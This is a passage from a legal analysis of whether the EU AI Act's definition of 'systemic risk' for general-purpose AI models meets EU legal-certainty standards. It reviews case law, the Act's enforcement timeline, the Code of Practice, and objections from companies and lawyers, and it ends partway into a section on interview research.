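# Legal certainty and the definition of systemic risk in the EU AI Act

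## What the AI Act asks of providers of the most capable models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and applies directly in every Member State. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants, and the rules for these depend on the risk the product carries. Chapter V concerns the models underneath such products, and its rules depend on what a model can do. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter. The Council, which represents the Member States' governments, and the European Parliament added it during the negotiations, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) recounts.

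Chapter V requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". Lawyers and companies disagree about whether that term is clear enough to base a legal duty on.

### Which models carry the extra duties

The Act's *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream systems or applications. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* explains that such a model becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as an interface. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

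The provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The definition applies whether the provider charges for the model or gives it away, and whether it is based inside or outside the EU.

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has some basic duties. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. The heavier duties apply only to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways in which a model can enter that class:

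- The model has "high-impact capabilities", which under Article 3(64) means that it is at least as capable as the most advanced models of its kind. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than a set amount of computation.
- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, using criteria in an annex to the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure, which normally begins with the provider. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the capability condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it, so the notification can be due before training ends. The provider may include arguments that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. The Commission rejects these arguments if it finds them insufficiently substantiated,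 and the model stays in the class.

The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified. A provider that disagrees with a designation based on the annex criteria can ask the Commission to reassess it, but only after six months and only with "objective, detailed and new reasons". The Commission has to keep a public list of the models in the class.

### What counts as a systemic risk

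Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" found in general-purpose AI models, and it must have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's fundamental rights, to health, safety or public security, or to society in general. The risk must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning that it can spread from the model into the many products and services that other companies build on it.

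The Act defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Article 3 now contains 70 definitions, but none explains when an impact is significant, what reach is, or how wide a spread counts as "at scale". In a public Q&A, the European Commission describes systemic risks more simply, but hardly more precisely, as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

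The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) determines which risks a provider must address under Article 55. It also bears on whether the provider has those duties at all, since under Article 52 a provider may argue that its model presents no systemic risks and should not be in the class. Any vagueness in the definition can therefore affect both which providers have the duties and what the duties require.

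### The duties and the fines

The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* contains four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including the sources of those risks, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
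- keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
- ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The dispute over clarity is mainly about the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This duty begins during development, before any customer has used the model, and the article does not state how low the provider must bring a risk. Some of the same uncertainty affects the evaluation duty, because adversarial testing is meant to identify and mitigate systemic risks, and a provider has to know what it is testing for.

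The duty to report serious incidents is more concrete, because Article 3(49) lists the outcomes that make an incident serious: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list still fits imperfectly, since it refers to incidents involving AI systems, while Article 55 applies to providers of models.

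A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a provider can be fined for breaching the Act's relevant provisions, ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, not carrying out a measure the Commission has requested, or not giving the Commission access to a model for evaluation.

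The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Because negligence is enough, a provider that honestly misunderstood what Article 55 required could still be fined if the Commission judged the misunderstanding careless.

### Who enforces the rules and who interprets them

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes enforcement of the Act as a whole as a hybrid, shared between the Member States and the Commission. For general-purpose AI models, however, the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V. National market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to act but cannot enforce the chapter themselves.

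The Commission does this work through its AI Office, which is part of its department for communications networks, content and technology rather than an independent agency. The Act provides that any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. Before the enforcement powers began, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model directly and require access to it, including its source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The Commission can also require a provider to mitigate a risk, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

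Two other bodies give advice. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model, which may lead to an evaluation or a designation. The AI Board has one representative from each Member State and helps keep the Act's application consistent across the Union. Neither body can fine a provider or settle what the law means.

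The Court of Justice of the European Union gives the final interpretation of "systemic risk" in the AI Act. The Commission must interpret the term to enforce the Act, but a provider can challenge its decisions before the EU courts. The courts can annul a decision, and they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Court of Justice can also declare a provision of an EU regulation invalid.

The Court distinguishes between a regulation's recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start that give the legislature's reasons, and its articles, which contain the rules. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, recitals do not bind on their own, but courts and authorities read the articles in their light. The Act's examples of systemic risks are in its recitals and Article 3(65) contains none, so a provider looking for concrete examples has to rely on text that is not binding on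 its own.

### From the first duties to the first information requests

The rules for models took effect in stages.

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Chapter V begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of models begin, including the power to fine |
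| 2 August 2027 | Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 must comply by this date |

For a year, providers had binding duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The European Commission reports that its AI Office spent that time in "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission still treats such dialogues as its first choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not sufficient. The last date in the table applies to older models, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply, according to Artificialintelligenceact.eu. Some models on the market today are therefore still in their adjustment period.

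The Commission soon used its formal powers. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August 2026, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen added that some providers had received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

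The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act a week before enforcement began. It mainly concerns high-risk AI systems, and it postpones the rules for these to December 2027 and August 2028. It does not change the 2024 provisions on models with systemic risk, including the definitions in Article 3(63) to (65), the classification rules, the duties in Article 55, the fines in Article 101 and the transition for older models.

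A few of the amendments concern matters close to these provisions. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by an implementing act, which is a binding measure, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The AI Office must receive adequate resources. The new articles also give it detailed powers to investigate AI systems, including those that a provider builds on its own model, though DLA Piper summarise them as a clarification of its powers over general-purpose AI models. The Commission already had exclusive competence over the models themselves.

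When the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act, they rewrote the Article 3 definition of "safety component", a term that helps to determine which AI systems are high-risk, because the old wording did not give providers "the necessary clarity". They left the definition of systemic risk, in the same article, unchanged. This is weak evidence that they thought it was clear, since the main purpose of the amendment was to deal with delays in the rules for high-risk systems. For now, any clarification will have to come from outside the text of the Act.

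### The complaint and its four questions

Critics argue that the term "systemic risk" is too open-ended for a provider to know what the law requires, so the provider has to guess and may be fined heavily if it guesses wrong.

The complaint combines several questions that a provider would ask separately, and the law may answer some of them better than others:

- Is my model covered? This depends on the classification rules in Articles 51 and 52.
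- Which risks must I assess? Here the provider has to apply the definition in Article 3(65) to a particular model.
- How far must I reduce them? Article 55 requires mitigation without stating an end point.
- Whose answer can I rely on? The Commission published guidelines on the scope of the duties in July 2025 (the Guidelines), and the same month brought a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), but only the Court can give an answer that binds everyone.

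## What legal certainty means in EU law

Legal certainty is a general principle of EU law that the Court of Justice developed in its judgments. It binds the EU's legislature and authorities, so the Court can annul a measure that breaches it or declare the measure inapplicable. Among other things, the principle restricts retroactive laws and requires rules to be clear. The complaint about "systemic risk" concerns the requirement that rules be clear.

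The Court describes this requirement in almost the same words from case to case. In *Intertanko*, a case about pollution from ships, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2008) said that rules should be clear and precise, so that people "may ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are" and can act accordingly. In *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), the Court had required that those affected by EU legislation be able to foresee how it will apply.

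The Court applies the test less strictly than the word "unequivocally" suggests. It has upheld provisions even when companies and governments disagreed about what they meant. Taken literally, the word would rule out most laws that use terms such as "reasonable", "serious" or "adequate".

### Three requirements that critics tend to merge

Critics usually object that the law is not clear enough. In EU law, this objection can rest on three different requirements, and a provision can meet one of them and fail another.

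| Requirement | Source | When it applies | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal certainty in general | The Court's case law | To every EU rule | Can the people bound by the rule find out what it requires? |
| Legality of offences and penalties | Article 49 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights | When a breach of the rule leads to a penalty | Could a person know in advance which acts or omissions would lead to a penalty? |
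| Limits on rights "provided for by law" | Article 52(1) of the Charter | When the rule limits a fundamental right | Does the law itself define how far the limit goes? |

The Charter is the EU's bill of rights and has the same legal rank as the EU's founding treaties. The Court calls the principle in Article 49 a "specific expression" of legal certainty, so it applies the general principle to cases that involve penalties. A confusing official form, for example, might breach the general principle but would raise no issue under Article 49 if people faced no penalty for filling it in wrongly.

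Article 49 refers to criminal offences, but in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015) the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same principle to fines for breaches of competition law. The Commission imposes those fines, although it is not a criminal court. They work much like the fines in the AI Act, except that their maximum is 10% of turnover. A provider of a model with systemic risk therefore has a good argument that Article 49 protects it too.

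Article 52(1) has a different purpose. It applies when a rule limits a Charter right, such as the freedom to conduct a business. In *Poland v Parliament and Council*, a case about online copyright, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the act that permits an interference with a right must itself define the scope of the interference. The legislature cannot simply leave an authority or a company to decide how much of the right remains. (Separate case law restricts how far the legislature may delegate political choices at all.)

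Limits on rights must also be proportionate, and for the Court this requires further clarity. The legislation must indicate the circumstances and conditions in which a measure may apply, and contain minimum safeguards against abuse.

Article 52(1) can protect people other than the companies that have the duty. In the copyright case it protected internet users, whose uploads the platforms might block. An AI provider that makes its model refuse certain requests to reduce a systemic risk may also limit what its users can find out. A challenge to Article 55 on this ground could therefore concern the users' rights as well as the provider's.

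### What makes the test stricter or more lenient

The Court of Justice requires more clarity from the law in some situations than in others. In *AC-Treuhand*, it said that foreseeability depends largely on the content of the text, the field it covers, and the number and status of those it addresses.

Since the 1980s the Court has said that legal certainty applies more strictly to rules with financial consequences, because those concerned have to know exactly what they owe. Many of the cases were disputes over specific sums in customs duties, taxes and farm payments.

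The standard is also higher when a rule carries penalties. A person must be able to tell from the wording of a provision, if necessary with the help of the courts' interpretation, what conduct will make them liable. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights also said that courts must not extend a criminal law to an accused person's disadvantage, for instance by analogy. That court is not an EU institution, but its judgments matter here because Charter rights that correspond to rights in the European Convention on Human Rights have the same meaning.

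It is less clear how much stricter the test for penalties is. When *Cantoni* was decided, a separate body, the European Commission of Human Rights, examined complaints before they reached the Strasbourg court. It thought the usual tests of foreseeability should apply more strictly to criminal offences, and it found a violation by fifteen votes to nine. The court unanimously found no violation and did not adopt the stricter formula.

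When a law limits fundamental rights, the strictness of the legal certainty requirement depends on the kind of interference. The Court of Justice said in *Poland* that safeguards matter more when the interference comes from an automated process. It also said restrictions on speech before publication require a "particularly tight legal framework".

The standard is easier to meet when a law applies to professionals. The Court expects them to take special care in judging the risks of their work, and a law can be foreseeable even if they need a lawyer to understand it. This is likely to count against providers of the most capable AI models, since most of them are large companies that can afford specialist advice.

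Taking legal advice does not remove the risk, however. In a case about the freight company Schenker, Austria's Supreme Court asked whether a company can escape a competition fine if it broke the law because of its lawyer's advice. The Court of Justice ruled that it cannot, as Managing IP's *CJEU rules that legal advice cannot protect companies from antitrust fines* reported. A company is therefore expected to consult a lawyer when the rules are unclear, but it still bears the consequences if the lawyer is wrong.

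The AI Act imposes heavy fines, which call for clearer rules, but it addresses professionals, who need less clarity. The Court has no formula for weighing these two factors. In both *Cantoni* and *AC-Treuhand*, the fined party was a professional and lost its case.

### Grey areas at the edges of a definition

An open-ended provision states a value or an aim and leaves those who apply it to work out its concrete content. Courts accept that legislatures need such provisions, and *Cantoni* gives the standard explanation.

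Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket in the French town of Sens. Only pharmacists could sell "medicinal products" in France, and a criminal court fined Cantoni 10,000 francs for selling vitamin C, hydrogen peroxide, 70% alcohol, mineral supplements and similar goods. The law defined a medicinal product partly as any substance "presented for treating or preventing disease". Cantoni argued that the definition was too vague to show which goods it covered.

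Disagreements among French appeal courts about the same kinds of products were good evidence for this. The appeal court in Douai classified vitamin C as a medicinal product in April 1987 and decided the opposite in February 1988.

The European Court of Human Rights still rejected the complaint. It said that laws have to apply generally and keep up with changing circumstances, so many of them use broad categories instead of exhaustive lists. Such categories often leave "grey areas at the fringes of the definition". Doubts about borderline cases do not make a provision unlawful as long as it is "sufficiently clear in the large majority of cases", and the courts' job is to resolve the doubts that remain.

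The Strasbourg court read the definition together with the French case law, so the definition did not have to pass this test on its own. The court treated as decisive the fact that, since 1957 at the latest, France's highest criminal court had never upheld a decision that a product of this kind was not medicinal. With legal advice, a supermarket manager should have realised that there was a real risk of prosecution. A new legal term has no such case law to clarify vague wording.

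Cantoni also argued that France could have published a list of medicinal products. The government replied that there were thousands of products and that the number changed almost daily. The court declined to say which method was better, because its task was only to decide whether France's method complied with the Convention. By the same reasoning, showing that the EU could have defined systemic risk more clearly does not by itself show that the existing definition is unlawful.

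In *PJSC Rosneft Oil Company v Her Majesty's Treasury and Others* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the reasoning of *Cantoni* to Article 49 of the Charter. The case concerned the sanctions that the EU imposed on Russia in 2014 over Ukraine. The sanctions regulation required Member States to penalise breaches, and the United Kingdom, then a member, had introduced criminal penalties. Rosneft, a Russian oil company with the state as its majority shareholder, objected to four expressions:

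- "waters deeper than 150 metres", because the regulation did not say from what point to measure the depth;
- "shale", because even geologists disagreed about what the term covers;
- "financial assistance", which might or might not include a bank's processing of a payment;
- "transferable securities", because it was unclear whether the ban covered certificates issued after the cut-off date for shares issued before it.

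Rosneft also argued that no state could attach criminal penalties to these rules until the Court had explained them. The Court disagreed on every point. It noted that the regulation defined "transferable securities" and gave examples of "financial assistance". The terms were not absolutely precise, but people could still know what conduct was criminal. Courts could clarify the terms gradually, as long as their interpretations were reasonably foreseeable.

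The Court then had to decide what "financial assistance" meant, and the arguments show how much disagreement the test allows. The Commission, the United Kingdom and Estonia said the term covered a bank's processing of a payment linked to a prohibited transaction, citing guidance the Commission had published. Germany and Rosneft said that merely processing a payment did not count, and France took a position in between.

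The Court of Justice chose the narrower meaning. It reasoned that grants, loans and export credit insurance require a bank to use its own resources, whereas a bank processing a payment only passes on a client's money. The term was therefore clear enough to support criminal penalties, even though the Commission and two governments had read it too broadly. The Court did not define "shale" or the point from which to measure 150 metres, because the British court had not explained why it needed the definitions to decide the case.

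### Undefined terms and first-time rulings

Sometimes a law does not define the disputed term. The directive in *Intertanko* required Member States to punish polluting discharges from ships if committed "with intent, recklessly or by serious negligence", but defined none of these terms. A group of shipping organisations led by Intertanko challenged "serious negligence". According to the marine insurer Steamship Mutual, the industry was concerned that negligence would be treated as serious if the pollution had serious consequences.

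The Court of Justice upheld the provision. It said that no legislature can describe in advance every situation in which someone might be careless. It also reasoned that all the Member States' legal systems use negligence to mean an unintentional breach of a duty of care, and that "serious" negligence can only mean a patent breach. Finally, because the measure was a directive, each Member State's own law would define the offence.

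The Court then defined serious negligence as an unintentional but patent breach of a duty of care that the person should have and could have complied with, given their knowledge, abilities and situation. This definition partly meets the industry's concern because it depends on the person's conduct, not on the amount of damage.

The argument about unpredictable situations applies easily to AI models. The rest of the reasoning is less helpful to the AI Act, because the Act is a regulation. Member States therefore do not write their own definitions of systemic risk, and the term has no history in national law comparable to that of negligence.

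*AC-Treuhand* instead concerned well-established terms that no EU court had yet applied to a company like AC-Treuhand. EU law prohibits "agreements between undertakings" and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. AC-Treuhand was a consultancy in Zurich that did not trade on the markets where chemical producers had formed cartels. It organised the producers' meetings, collected their sales data and offered to mediate when they disagreed. The Commission fined it €174,000 for each of two cartels.

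The firm argued that it could not have foreseen this. Its involvement had ended in 2000, and the first court judgment against a consultancy in this position came in 2008. In a 2003 decision against the same firm, the Commission had accepted that holding such a company liable was to some extent new.

The Court of Justice rejected AC-Treuhand's argument. A company can be liable without a previous ruling on the same conduct if the result was reasonably foreseeable at the time. Earlier judgments had interpreted "agreement" and "concerted practice" broadly, and in 1980 the Commission had found that another consultancy broke the law by helping to run a cartel. AC-Treuhand should therefore have expected the outcome, if necessary after taking legal advice.

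The first provider fined under Article 55 could point out that AC-Treuhand's lawyers had decades of competition cases to consult, while no comparable body of rulings exists on systemic risks from AI models. Being the first provider to be fined would not be a defence on its own.

### Duties that set an aim and leave the method open

*Poland v Parliament and Council* is the closest of these cases to the duty to mitigate systemic risks, because it concerned a law that required companies to achieve a result without specifying how. That law, a 2019 EU directive, makes certain online platforms liable when users upload copyrighted works without permission. To avoid liability, a platform must show, among other things, that it made its "best efforts" to keep specific works off its service, "in accordance with high industry standards of professional diligence".

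Depending on the number and type of uploads, platforms may be able to do this only with automatic filters. Poland argued that the directive contained no clear and precise rule on how to carry out the duty and gave platforms "carte blanche" to use filters that would also block lawful material.

The Court of Justice agreed that the duty limited users' freedom of expression, and it held the EU legislature responsible for this even though private companies operate the filters. But the Court found that the limit was still "provided for by law", because a law may use terms open enough to keep pace with changing circumstances. It added that it may even be necessary to let companies choose their own measures, because this respects their freedom to conduct a business and allows them to pick what suits their resources.

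The Court accepts that the freedom to choose measures can benefit a company, which makes it harder for a provider to object that Article 55 does not prescribe specific ones.

The copyright directive also had firm limits, and the Court relied on them heavily:

- Platforms must not prevent users from uploading lawful material, and here the directive requires an actual result, not just best efforts.
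- The duty to block a work begins only after the copyright holder has given the platform the relevant and necessary information about it.
- The directive does not allow a general obligation to monitor content.
- Users must have a quick and effective way to complain if a platform blocks lawful material.

The Court dismissed Poland's action. Its press release, *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), says the duty comes with "the necessary safeguards". The directive did not prescribe a method, but a platform knew which works it had to look for and what it must not block.

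The Court also applied the general rule that, if the wording of an EU law allows several readings, it prefers one that is compatible with the Treaties and the Charter. The Court may therefore uphold a vague provision by interpreting it more narrowly than its critics do.

Poland relied on users' rights under Article 52(1), so the Court did not have to decide under Article 49 whether a platform could foresee a penalty for breaching an open-ended duty. Companies have since raised legal-certainty arguments against the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 platform law, in the *Zalando* and *Amazon* cases.

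### Measures that failed

Some measures have failed for lack of legal certainty, including several that people could not read or could not match to the law in force. *Van Es Douane Agenten* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 1996) concerned a 1974 Commission regulation on the customs classification of goods. The EU later adopted a new classification system, and the Commission failed to update the regulation to fit it. The Court held that the regulation had ceased to apply on 1 January 1988 because legal certainty required it.

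*Heinrich* concerned aviation security rules that the EU had put in an annex and not published in its Official Journal. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that authorities could not enforce those rules against individuals, who must be able to read a law before it can bind them.

In *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities*, the Court annulled a Commission document that required Member States to report financial data on certain public companies every year, because the Commission had not stated a legal basis for this new duty. The Commission had presented the document as an explanation of an existing directive.

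Vague wording was not the deciding issue in any of these cases, so they are of limited use for challenging Article 3(65), which is part of a published regulation in force.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), a more relevant case, the Court declared invalid a directive that made telecommunications companies store data about almost everyone's calls and messages, partly because it lacked clear and precise rules on how far the intrusion could go. The directive allowed authorities to use the data against "serious crime" but left each Member State to define that term, and it set no objective criterion to limit the authorities' access.

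The Court can therefore strike down a law that the European Parliament and the Council have passed if its rules are not clear and precise enough. But the Court reviewed that directive strictly because it intruded seriously on the private lives of most people in Europe. A company's freedom to conduct its business has weaker protection. In *Rosneft* the Court accepted that an important public objective could justify even significant harm to some companies.

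### Questions that a provision must survive

The judgments suggest six questions to ask about each disputed provision of the AI Act:

- Can the people it binds read it in a published, up-to-date text that has a legal basis?
- Is it clear in the large majority of cases, so that doubts arise only at the edges?
- Do definitions, examples, earlier judgments or familiar legal concepts help to resolve those doubts?
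- Could a professional with good legal advice reasonably foresee which conduct would lead to a fine?
- If it leaves the choice of measures to the company, does it make clear what the company must achieve and what it must not do?
- If it limits a fundamental right, does the law itself define the limit and provide safeguards that match its seriousness?

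## What companies and their lawyers have objected to

If the companies bound by Article 55 cannot work out what "systemic risk" means, that is evidence against the definition, though not decisive evidence. In *Cantoni*, even disagreement between French courts did not make a definition unlawful. Companies have often complained of legal uncertainty under the AI Act, but most of their complaints are about the voluntary Code or the Act as a whole, including its rules for high-risk AI systems, rather than this definition.

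### Who signed the Code and who refused

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers whose models have systemic risk, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), so a complaint about the Code may have nothing to do with systemic risk.

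Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that go far beyond the Act. Kaplan did not name the uncertainties. His complaint was that the Code had added uncertainty to the Act, not that the Act's own definition of systemic risk was unclear.

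Meta still has to comply with the Act. According to ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*, the EU expects companies that do not sign to show compliance by other means, and they may face more scrutiny.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different course. On 31 July 2025 it said that parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But it also said that one portion promoted AI safety, and it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI therefore accepted the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk and rejected the parts that apply to every provider.

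Google signed the whole Code but objected to slow approvals, to requirements that go beyond EU copyright law and to demands that might expose trade secrets. These objections concern the Act and the Code in general, not the meaning of systemic risk.

The Commission named 26 companies as the Code's first signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, and xAI, which had signed only one chapter. The 21 include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

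These signatures do not show that the companies find the rules clear. Many signatories are small and probably have no model with systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter does not apply to them for now. The larger ones had other reasons to sign. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and observers expected them to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

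### The chief executives' request for a pause

On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code appeared, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies wrote to the Commission asking it to pause parts of the Act for two years, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published the letter under the heading "Stop the Clock".

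The signatories complained about "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". They wanted the pause to cover both high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Their specific reason for including the models was that the duties would begin in August and the Commission had still not released the Code. The Commission released it a week later, which removed that reason. The letter does not mention systemic risk.

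Most of the signatories, including the heads of Airbus, Carrefour, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies, run companies that mainly use AI and do not develop the most advanced models. Two of the model developers among them, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, later signed the Code. After reading it, they evidently thought they could work with it, or at least that signing was safer than refusing.

The Commission declined to offer a general grace period at that stage. Virkkunen had said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act*.

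Civil-society groups replied within a week. On 9 July, 43 associations, including the digital-rights network EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC, asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*.

The EU granted half of what the chief executives had asked for. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

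### Too vague, or too prescriptive?

On the day the Code came out, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe), a trade body for technology companies, said that it imposed "a disproportionate burden". Boniface de Champris, its senior policy manager, made several separate complaints:

- **The safety measures in the Code.** He accepted that the drafters had made them clearer but called them "overly prescriptive", giving external evaluations as an example.
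- **The copyright measures in the Code.** These included vague plans for new ways to opt out, which he said created additional legal uncertainty.
- **The Act in general.** Negotiators had rushed it, he said, and it badly needed clear guidance. The Commission had not yet published the Guidelines, which followed eight days later.

Unlike an open-ended rule, a prescriptive one can be clear but too demanding. CCIA Europe understood what the Code required on external evaluations and objected that it was too much. The only vagueness it specifically identified was in the copyright chapter.

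Trade bodies had made similar points about the drafts. Twelve digital associations said the third draft's reporting duties were still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. In a joint statement on the website of EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, signatories including CCIA Europe and the Business Software Alliance warned that the Code risked "creating legal uncertainty" unless the drafters changed it.

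The trade bodies' complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act conflicts with the Code's stated purpose. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes a statement that the Code guides providers on their existing obligations "without creating new ones". Even if the trade bodies are right, a voluntary code that goes beyond the Act does not make the Act itself unclear.

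*Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, an unsigned 2026 paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for a pause in the whole framework, including the rules for general-purpose models, until at least August 2028, arguing that a coordinated delay would provide legal certainty. Its objection to "overly broad and ambiguous" wording concerns a proposed ban on AI systems that undress people in pictures, not the definition of systemic risk.

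The civil-society groups that took part in drafting the Code had the opposite worry, that leaving providers to choose which risks to consider would let them do less. In 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), they objected that a draft treated too many risks as optional. External assessors would then look only at the risks the provider had identified, and the provider could refuse to give other companies information about the optional risks it had not selected.

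Several members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed late changes to the general-purpose AI Code of Practice that weakened its provisions on risk assessment and mitigation, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that providers had "obtained important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold the Code.

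### What lawyers say

Law firms have less reason than trade bodies to ask for a lighter duty, although they earn money from unclear law. After enforcement began in August 2026, the London firm Slaughter and May published *The EU AI Act*, a briefing on the main difficulties for providers. It found a "fundamental lack of clarity around many of the key definitions", but the definition it discussed at length was "AI system". The firm's lawyers could not tell where traditional software ends and AI begins, or where one system ends and the next begins.

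The firm also criticised the rules on systemic risk, mainly over which models they cover. It pointed out that a specialised model for biological research or for finding software vulnerabilities could be very dangerous and still fall outside the rules, which apply only to general-purpose models. It also thought the computation threshold could cover too many models and miss some capable ones. The lawyers explained systemic risks using the examples in the Act's recitals and did not complain that the term was unclear.

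Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, described the first months of enforcement in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). The August 2026 requests included extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler had found the AI Office very cooperative before August, but it now expects providers to have checked for themselves whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk. Providers that have put off the question because the law seemed unclear may have to answer it at short notice.

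The criticism most directly about the definition comes from an academic, Karathanasis, in *The Regulatory Interplay Between the AI Act and the DSA* (2025). He argues that undefined terms and a lack of specific thresholds lead to "over-assessment", in which providers carry out exhaustive and expensive evaluations to protect themselves rather than to prevent harm. He recommends guidelines that put the severity and probability of risks into numbers or categories. Yet the published summary of his paper calls the Act's definition of systemic risk "precise and formal", because the DSA has no formal definition of the term.

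### Interviews with companies and civil society

Public statements show what companies want the Commission to hear. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) studied the problems more systematically in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Costas was responsible for the empirical findings, and Hacker and Kilian for the legal analysis and proposals.

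The researchers held 15 interviews in September and October 2025, after the Commission had published the Code and the Guidelines. They also ran a workshop with 15 participants. They chose a mix of small and large companies and civil-society groups, from fields such as banking, healthcare, manufacturing and law. Two researchers then grouped similar statements in the transcripts into themes and checked that they were coding consistently.

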